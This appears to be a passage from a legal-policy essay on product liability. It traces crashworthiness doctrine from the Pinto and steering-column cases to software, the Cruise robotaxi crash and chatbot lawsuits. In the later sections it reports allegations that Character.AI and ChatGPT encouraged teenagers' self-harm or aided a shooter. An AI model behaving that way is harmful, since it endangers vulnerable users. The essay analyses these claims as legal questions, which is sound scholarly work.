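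The U.S. Supreme Court reversed in *Williamson v. Mazda Motor of America, Inc.* (2011). Breyer, writing again, explained that a regulation offering a choice of options blocks a lawsuit only if keeping that choice open was a significant objective of the regulation. The department had wanted variety in 1984 because it thought variety would promote safety, but it did not have that aim in 1989. It believed shoulder belts were safer, expected people to accept them and even encouraged manufacturers to fit them beside aisles. It left them optional there mainly because they cost more to install in those seats.

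That judgment about cost was not enough to preempt the claim. Breyer reasoned that most safety standards involve weighing costs and benefits, so if that alone blocked lawsuits, every federal minimum would become a maximum. The department had also noted that costs were falling. The government's lawyers told the Court that the standard did not preempt the family's claim, whereas in *Geier* they had argued for preemption. Breyer gave weight to their view in both cases.

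All eight justices who took part agreed that the Williamsons could sue, but Justice Thomas objected to the reasoning. He wrote that the text of Standard 208 gave manufacturers a choice in both cases, and that the only difference was the majority's "psychoanalysis" of the regulators. He would have relied on the savings clause alone. His criticism is strong on predictability, because a carmaker choosing a belt in 1992 could read the standard but could hardly know how much the regulators cared about its freedom to choose. His rule would be clearer, but it would also let a jury undo a phase-in that regulators had planned for safety reasons.

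In a separate opinion, Justice Sotomayor wrote that courts should find preemption only where evidence shows that the regulator's safety goal depended on manufacturers having options. The default after *Williamson* is therefore close to what the Eighth Circuit said in 1968, with an exception for standards that depend on manufacturers having a choice. By 2011 the dispute over shoulder belts had little effect on new cars, because federal rules already required them in the seats where carmakers once had a choice.

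### The steering column

Preemption determines who can sue, which is a separate question from whether lawsuits or standards changed the cars themselves. The steering column is a good place to begin because it was the part at issue in *Larsen*. An energy-absorbing column, unlike the solid shaft in Larsen's Corvair, collapses lengthwise under load when the front of the car pushes it back or the driver's chest hits the wheel.

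General Motors, Chrysler and American Motors fitted energy-absorbing steering columns to their 1967 models, and Ford followed in 1968. Standards 203 and 204 took effect on 1 January 1968. Standard 203 limits the force on a dummy torso that strikes the steering wheel, and Standard 204 limits how far the column can move backwards when the car hits a barrier at 30 miles per hour. The Eighth Circuit decided *Larsen* on 11 March 1968, ten weeks after the standards took effect and well over a year after the first of these columns went on sale.

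The ruling therefore cannot explain the new columns. When engineers were preparing the 1967 models, the leading appeal decision was still *Evans*, which favoured the carmakers. Fear of future lawsuits may still have played some part, since people like Larsen were already suing. But in 1965 the General Services Administration, which buys cars for the federal government, included an impact-absorbing steering column in its requirements for 1967 models. Carmakers also knew by 1966 that Congress was likely to regulate them. The timing suggests that government purchasing and the prospect of regulation influenced this device more directly than liability did.

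The benefit of the columns is easier to establish than the reason carmakers installed them. In 1981 Charles Kahane, an NHTSA statistician, estimated that the new steering assemblies reduced a driver's risk of death in a frontal crash by about 12 percent. In a 2015 report he estimated that they had saved about 80,000 lives by the end of 2012. Both estimates come from comparing cars with and without the new assemblies, so they measure the effect of the columns but not what led carmakers to install them.

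### The Pinto and the memo

The best-known lawsuit in which a carmaker was punished over crash design involved the Ford Pinto. In May 1972 Lilly Gray's six-month-old Pinto stalled on a California freeway, and a Ford Galaxie hit it from behind. The Pinto's fuel tank sat behind the rear axle, with only 9 or 10 inches of crushable space. According to the plaintiffs' expert, the impact pushed the tank against the differential housing, where a flange or bolt punctured it. Gray died of her burns, and her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw, survived with severe burns over his whole body.

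In 1978 a jury awarded Grimshaw $2,516,000 in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages, and awarded Gray's family $559,680. The trial judge refused Ford a new trial on the condition that the punitive award be cut to $3.5 million. The California Court of Appeal upheld the judgment in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981). It described crash tests in which Pintos and Pinto prototypes leaked fuel after impacts at about 21 miles per hour, and it listed the costs of possible design changes. For $15.30 a car, Ford could have added a reinforced rear structure, a smooth axle, a better bumper and more crush space, which would have kept the tank safe when a Galaxie struck the car at 34 to 38 miles per hour.

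That account is one-sided because Ford was appealing a jury's verdict, so the court had to take the evidence in the light most favourable to the plaintiffs. The court put the Galaxie's speed at impact at 28 to 37 miles per hour. Ford's main argument at trial was that the Galaxie had not slowed down and was going faster than 50, a speed at which it would have been much harder to blame the fire on the design. The crash speed therefore mattered to Ford's liability for the same reason as in *Dreisonstok*.

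Outside the courtroom, a Ford memo became more famous than the crash tests. Mother Jones' *Pinto Madness* (1977) claimed that Ford had waited eight years to fix the Pinto because an internal cost-benefit analysis showed that earlier changes would not be profitable. The magazine also printed the sums, in Mother Jones' *11 vs burn death* (1977):

| | Number | Value or cost of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
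| Burn deaths avoided | 180 | $200,000 | $36.00 million |
| Serious burn injuries avoided | 180 | $67,000 | $12.06 million |
| Burned vehicles avoided | 2,100 | $700 | $1.47 million |
| Total benefit | | | $49.53 million |
| Cars and light trucks modified | 12.5 million | $11 | $137.50 million |

On these figures, the change would cost almost three times what it was worth. The result depends heavily on the value assigned to a life. If the other figures stay the same, the change would break even at about $690,000 per death avoided.

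The law professor Gary Schwartz showed in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991), as summarised by WardsAuto, that the memo concerned fuel leaks in rollovers of American vehicles in general, not rear-end crashes of Pintos. The heading that Mother Jones itself printed refers to a "Static Rollover Test". Ford wrote the memo in 1973, after the Pinto was on sale, to persuade NHTSA not to adopt a proposed rule. Ford based the $200,000 on NHTSA's own figure for the cost of a death to society. The memo did not compare the cost of a safer car with the cost of paying off victims.

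Schwartz concluded from the trial record that a stronger bumper, a smooth differential and extra structural members would have cost about $9 a car and made the Pinto appreciably safer. He thought Ford had probably rejected them to save money, knowing that more people would die. An engineers' report from April 1971, which the jury did see, also discussed the savings from delaying changes to Ford's fuel systems.

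Despite the verdict, it is not clear that those changes would pass a risk-utility test. NHTSA counted 27 deaths in Pinto rear-impact fires between 1970 and mid-1977. Valued at $200,000 each, those deaths come to $5.4 million, while making $15.30 of improvements to each of 1.5 million cars would have cost about $23 million. This rough comparison leaves out burn injuries and later deaths, and it includes people who might have died even in a safer car. It suggests that Ford could have lost only if jurors put a far higher value on life than federal regulators did, or if they thought a company should not make the calculation at all. Two weeks before the case went to the jury, the court in *Barker* had told juries to weigh a design's risks against its benefits. Yet the appeal court treated Ford's weighing of lives against profits as evidence of malice. Schwartz thought this tension made companies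 reluctant to analyse safety openly.

The Pinto's actual record was also mixed. *Polishing up the Pinto* (2005) gives figures collected by Schwartz that show 7.0 fatal accidents with fire a year per million Pintos, against 7.3 for small cars generally and 6.8 for all vehicles. The Pinto did worse in rear-end crashes with fire, the kind that burned Grimshaw. Its fatality rate in those crashes from 1975 to 1980 was about 22 percent higher than that of other small cars. Even this gap is hard to interpret, because the comparison group included the Volkswagen Beetle, which had its engine at the back and its tank at the front.

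The first federal fuel-system standard, Standard 301, tested only frontal impacts. Regulators proposed a rear-impact test in 1969 and changed the proposal in 1970, but the test did not apply until the 1977 model year. Manufacturers sold millions of cars in the meantime, and a Pinto could meet every federal standard and still have a dangerous fuel tank. In 1983 NHTSA estimated that the stronger standard had reduced the fatality rate by 27 percent, although *Polishing up the Pinto* cautions that this is a percentage of a relatively small number. The agency later raised the rear-impact test speed from 30 to 50 miles per hour.

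The standard changed only new cars, so fixing those already on the road depended on a recall. NHTSA had turned down a request to investigate the Pinto in 1974 for lack of evidence. It opened an investigation in August 1977, just after *Pinto Madness* appeared, and decided in May 1978 that the fuel system was defective. In June Ford agreed to recall about 1.5 million Pintos and similar Mercury Bobcats. Ford fitted a plastic shield between the tank and the bolts, a longer filler pipe and a better seal.

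The investigation was already under way when the $125 million verdict came, four months before the recall, so the verdict may not have caused the recall. Lawsuits probably did more by bringing information to light. Lawyers preparing cases against Ford gave material to the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, which petitioned NHTSA and passed the material on to Mother Jones. Lawsuits can also give outsiders access to the companies' own crash tests, which are otherwise hard to obtain. A study of damages alone would miss this benefit.

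### What made cars safer

Cars became much safer after the 1960s. Kahane's 2015 report has the broadest estimate of how much vehicle technology contributed. He took NHTSA's estimates of how much each device reduces deaths, applied them to records of fatal crashes, and calculated how many more people would have died without the devices. He estimated that they saved 613,501 lives from 1960 to 2012, including 329,715 saved by seat belts. The number saved each year rose from 115 in 1960 to 27,621 in 2012.

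Those estimates are for technologies, not regulations. Kahane included equipment that carmakers fitted before a standard required it, and improvements that no standard required. More than half of the total depended on people wearing their belts, which state laws and police enforcement encouraged. Because his model starts from crashes that happened, it cannot show whether people in safer cars drive less carefully. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that they did, and that this had cancelled out the benefit of the early standards. Later research has generally found a much smaller effect.

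John Graham, a policy researcher, tried to isolate the effect of liability in *Does Liability Promote the Safety of Motor Vehicles?* (1991). His case studies, which included the Pinto, followed specific safety problems through design decisions, regulation, publicity and lawsuits. He found little evidence that expanded liability had been necessary for the improvements. He thought consumer demand, regulation and engineers' sense of professional responsibility would have been enough, although liability seemed to have sped up some changes.

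Even if liability only made safety improvements come sooner, as Graham found, that can save many lives when millions of cars are involved. His finding also depends on a judgment about what manufacturers would have done without lawsuits, and case studies of a few well-known defects cannot show how often the fear of a lawsuit led engineers to drop a bad design before anyone was hurt.

In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010), the economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell used evidence of this kind to argue that liability for widely sold products, such as cars, may not be worth its cost if it adds little safety. Regulators and the fear of losing customers already give companies strong reasons to make these products safe, they wrote, and most victims already have some insurance. They estimated that for every dollar that reaches an injured person, lawyers and administration cost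 about another dollar.

Law professors John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky replied the same year in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, arguing that weak statistical evidence of deterrence does not show that lawsuits fail to deter, and that markets and regulators leave gaps for lawsuits to fill. They also rejected the idea that safety and insurance are all that matter, because the law lets an injured person hold a company to account for a wrong. The Pinto supports their point about gaps, since regulators had no rear-impact test and declined to investigate in 1974. But the right to hold a company to account is a separate justification for liability, and it would not show that lawsuits make cars safer.

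Better data may not settle the argument, because carmakers mostly sell the same models nationwide. A strict rule in California affects the design of cars sold in Texas, so comparing deaths in the two states reveals little about the rule's effect. Federal standards also apply nationwide, but each has an effective date, so researchers can compare cars built before and after it. Liability grew gradually through many rulings, which makes its effects harder to find.

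Recent figures also leave cause and effect unclear. Law360's *Motor Vehicles Lead Product Liability Litigation, Report Says* reports that an analysis by the legal data company Lex Machina found that motor vehicle cases made up half of the product liability lawsuits filed in 2025 outside multidistrict litigation, where federal courts group similar cases together. Vehicle lawsuits and recalls had both risen in recent years. Recalls may be prompting people to sue, lawsuits may be exposing defects that lead to recalls, or worsening quality may be causing both.

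## Applying the doctrine to software and AI

Software companies have rarely had to pay for failures in their products. Most failures cause users to lose work or money, and tort law seldom covers those losses. But software now steers vehicles and holds long conversations with teenagers, and injured people have begun to sue over it, making the same kinds of claims as the plaintiffs in Greenman and Larsen.

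### Crashworthy code

In *Crashworthy Code* (2019), the law professor Bryan Choi proposed extending crashworthiness to software that controls physical things, such as cars, drones and medical devices. He argues that software is so complex that no amount of testing can guarantee that a program will not fail. A company can spend heavily on quality and "still emerge with errors so basic a jury would be appalled" (quoted in Margot Kaminski's review for Jotwell). Such an error is therefore weak evidence of how careful the company was. Choi also rejects liability for every failure, because he thinks it would delay useful machines without improving their code.

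Choi would instead hold programmers to the duty *Larsen* imposed on carmakers, to take reasonable care to limit the harm from crashes that are bound to happen. A court would separate the start of a software failure from what followed, and judge the company on whether its design included adequate fault tolerance. Fault tolerance means containing an error once it has happened, for example with a separate monitor that cuts the power when the main program stops responding. The maker of a robot lawn mower would not be liable merely because the mower lost track of its position, but it could be liable if nothing then stopped the blade.

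The analogy is weakest on who caused the crash. General Motors did not cause the collision that injured Larsen, whereas a software company wrote the program that failed. Carmakers also remained liable for defects that cause crashes, as Ford was in *Vandermark*, and crashworthiness added to that liability. Choi would largely replace liability for causing the crash with a crashworthiness duty, so his rule is more lenient toward software companies than *Larsen* was toward carmakers. He argues that courts cannot sensibly judge prevention. That seems too strong, since a court could at least ask whether a company used the normal methods in its field.

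Choi's rule also works best when some time passes between the error and the injury. Suppose the program in a hospital pump delivers a fatal dose in a single step. A court can still ask whether an independent limit on the dose would have stopped it. But that limit would have prevented the entire injury, so the court has nothing to divide, and the claim is an ordinary design defect claim. Choi's approach still directs the court to the missing limit, which is probably easier to judge than the bug.

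### The Cruise robotaxi

*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the distinct stages of a San Francisco accident on 2 October 2023, using reports commissioned by Cruise, the General Motors subsidiary that ran the robotaxi. A woman was crossing against the signal when a Nissan hit her at 21.7 miles per hour and threw her towards the next lane. The Nissan's driver fled. About three seconds after the first impact, the robotaxi hit her at 18.6 miles per hour, and its left front wheel ran over her. It braked to a stop, but a twentieth of a second later it set off again to pull out of traffic. It dragged her about 20 feet and stopped with a tire on at least one of her legs.

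The pullover was itself a safety feature. Cruise had designed the car to clear the road after a side impact, and the software wrongly classified the crash as one. According to Koopman, the technical report identified no hardware or software fault, so this looks like a design defect rather than a broken part. One fault-tolerance feature did help, because the car detected that its wheels were slipping and slowed to a stop when it might otherwise have dragged the pedestrian up to 100 feet.

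Koopman thinks the car should at least have waited for a remote operator's permission to move. A stationary robotaxi can block traffic and fire engines, which was already a source of tension between Cruise and the city. Under a risk-utility test, that drawback looks small when the car has just hit something it can no longer locate.

If the case had gone to trial on the pullover, the jury would have had to compare the woman's injuries with those she would have suffered had the robotaxi stayed where it first stopped. Even then, both impacts and the wheel would have hurt her. Scraping injuries from the road would mostly have come from the drag. The cause of any broken bones in her legs would be harder to determine, because the car had run over her before the pullover and was resting on her leg after it. Under *Huddell*, she would have to separate these injuries herself. Under section 16 of the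 Third Restatement, if the drag had made her injuries substantially worse and nobody could divide them by cause, Cruise would be liable for all of them, including the part caused by the Nissan.

The comparison changes if the alleged defect is slow braking. The woman entered the robotaxi's lane 0.78 seconds before it hit her, and the technical report concluded that braking when she entered would have avoided contact. If the alternative design is a car that brakes at that moment, the enhanced injury is all the harm she suffered after the Nissan hit her. Cruise staff called it "unrealistic" to expect the car to track a pedestrian through such a collision, but the technical report accepted that at least some human drivers would have braked or swerved.

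The pedestrian would not have needed *Larsen* to sue over the dragging, because the robotaxi caused it directly. The enhanced-injury rule would be useful here for separating Cruise's liability from the Nissan driver's, but no court had to apply it. Cruise settled with her for between $8 million and $12 million, according to press reports collected by the AI Incident Database. That range does not show how much of her injury either side attributed to the dragging.

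### Whether a chatbot is a product

A robotaxi is plainly a product, but a chatbot is less clearly one, because Section 402A gives only physical goods as examples and courts have generally refused to treat words and ideas as products. One court, for example, rejected a product liability claim alleging that a video game had inspired a stabbing.

The leading ruling on chatbots concerns Sewell Setzer III, who died by suicide in February 2024, aged 14. His mother, Megan Garcia, alleged that he had become addicted to Character.AI, an app on which he exchanged romantic and sexual messages with chatbots playing fictional characters. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida allowed the product liability claims to go forward. She held that the app was a product insofar as the claims arose from its defects rather than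 from "ideas or expressions within the app." The alleged defects included the lack of age checks or a way to report problems, and characters programmed with human mannerisms such as stuttering. Conway also declined to hold, at that stage, that a chatbot's output is speech protected by the First Amendment.

Conway had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, so she did not find that the app was defective or that it caused Sewell's death. No jury will decide either point, because Garcia agreed in January 2026 to settle with Character Technologies and Google. Law professor Eric Goldman suggested in the blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early rulings like this one may give plaintiffs false hope.

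Conway based this distinction partly on a case about the Lyft app, which had allegedly distracted a driver. The app's content hardly mattered in that case, whereas in Garcia's the words were the immediate source of the harm. Conway answered that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the design defects. That argument is persuasive for age checks, which might have kept Sewell off the app, but less so for the model itself, because the training that makes a character affectionate also determines what it writes.

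The same dispute is now before other courts. California has coordinated a group of suits against OpenAI, and The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) gives the plaintiffs' summary of eight of them, five of which involve deaths. The California Superior Court's order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) is procedural, and the title does not mean that a judge has found ChatGPT to be a product. OpenAI denies that it is one. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, counted eight new suits by state attorneys general and five new private complaints in one week of October.

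Plaintiffs can avoid the question by suing in negligence, as Larsen did. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* reports that in March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features. It argues that courts should now extend product liability to such features.

### Foreseeable harm and a safer model

OpenAI's defence to three suits over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University resembles General Motors' argument about intended use. The plaintiffs say that ChatGPT helped or encouraged the gunman. The company replied that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). In October it added that it is not liable for the criminal use of factual information (Law360, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*).

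General Motors lost because collisions in general were foreseeable, even though it could not have predicted Larsen's particular collision. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, notes that some scholars would also treat AI failures as foreseeable in kind, even when nobody could predict the specific case. Judge Conway took a similar view when she found that Character Technologies owed a duty of care, because Garcia had alleged that the company knew of the risks when it released the app.

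OpenAI's position is stronger than General Motors' in one respect, because a person who deliberately commits murder stands between the chatbot and the victims and might have found the same facts elsewhere. *Dreisonstok* also shows that foreseeability alone does not make a risk unreasonable. The argument is weaker in the suicide cases if, as plaintiffs often allege, the user told the chatbot about the danger. Yao explains that a recent California law, AB 316, bars companies from arguing, as a standalone defence, that their system acted autonomously.

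Where the law requires a reasonable alternative design, the easiest alternatives to describe are features around the model, such as age checks, alerts to parents, or a rule that ends a conversation about self-harm and offers a crisis line. Engineers can estimate what these features cost and how often they fail. A better-trained model is harder to specify, because retraining to fix one behaviour can change others.

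Software has an advantage over cars here because experts can repeat the event. Suppose, with invented figures, that they feed a user's last messages to the original model 100 times and it encourages self-harm in eight of them, while an alternative model does so in two. Showing that the alternative would probably have answered safely would prove little, because the original also answers safely 92 times out of 100. The useful figure is the fall in the rate of dangerous answers, here 75 percent. The jury would also need to know whether the alternative turned away people who wanted help, a drawback comparable to the safer lathe clamp pinching fingers. This test covers only one reply, though, and a different answer early in a long conversation would have changed what the user wrote afterwards.

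California plaintiffs may not need to show an alternative design. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) describes how the parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, rely partly on the consumer-expectations test. After *Harcourt*, they will probably have to show that consumers share some minimum standard for how a chatbot should respond to a suicidal teenager. That seems easier than showing a shared standard for a car with a toddler in the driver's seat, but it may still be hard because chatbots are new and people use them for very different things.

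### Who should bear the cost

Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, criticizes broad AI liability. He points out that American attempts to pass general liability laws for software have mostly failed, but that judges could impose the same liability through tort law without a new statute. He has proposed that developers who meet standards set by licensed private bodies be protected from some tort claims. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, shares Ball's distrust of new AI statutes but has more faith in judges. Dickinson argues that ordinary tort law can already handle AI, and that laws written for one technology become outdated and tend to protect large companies.

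Others want stricter liability than *Greenman* imposes. The law professor Gabriel Weil argued in 2024 that courts should treat the training and deployment of advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting. An injured person would still have to prove that the AI caused the harm, but would not have to prove a defect, which would remove the arguments about products and alternative designs. Weil would also allow punitive damages when a smaller accident reveals a risk of catastrophe, because a company could never pay for the catastrophe itself.

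The case for some liability is stronger for chatbots than it was for cars. Polinsky and Shavell's doubts about liability rested partly on the work of regulators, but no American agency tests chatbots the way NHTSA tests cars. Ball's worry about cost is still fair, particularly for strict liability without a defect, because a chatbot with many millions of users will talk to many people who later come to harm for other reasons.

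Both *Greenman* and Weil's proposal depend on the company being able to pay. Character.AI's owner announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company said that a buyer had bid over $32 million for its platform, subject to court approval. That $32 million would cover at most four claims of the size Cruise reportedly paid one pedestrian, even if no other creditor took a share. The lawsuits may not have caused the bankruptcy, but the sale shows how little a small AI company may have left for the people it injures. Liability also deters a company less when it is near insolvency, because it has less to lose from another verdict.

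Compulsory insurance would help, and Weil supports it. Plaintiffs can also sue a richer company further up the chain. Garcia also sued Google, which had supplied Character Technologies with computing power and later agreed to a $2.7 billion deal to license that company's model. Holding Google liable would resemble the rule in *Vandermark*, which made the dealer liable alongside Ford, although Google argued that it had neither made nor distributed the app.

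### Legislation in Europe and the United States

The European Union has settled by legislation much of what American judges are still deciding. Its Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, treats software as a product, including AI systems and programs that run in the cloud. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, the date by which member states must write it into national law. The directive exempts only open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, contrary to Ball's claim that the EU's rules do not apply to open-source software or AI systems. The AI measure that the EU abandoned was a separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive.

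Liability under the new directive is strict, and a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts may consider a system's ability to keep learning after its release. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect or its causal link to the injury once the claimant shows that it is likely. The manufacturer can then rebut the presumption. The directive also allows member states to set up compensation schemes for people injured by insolvent companies. But under its recitals, information is not a product, so European courts may still have to separate a chatbot's design from its words, as Conway did.

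US Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025, and it remains a proposal. It would classify AI systems as products and create a federal claim against their developers, so plaintiffs would no longer have to argue over whether a chatbot is a product. For design defects, the bill would generally follow the Third Restatement, which means they would usually still have to show a reasonable alternative design.
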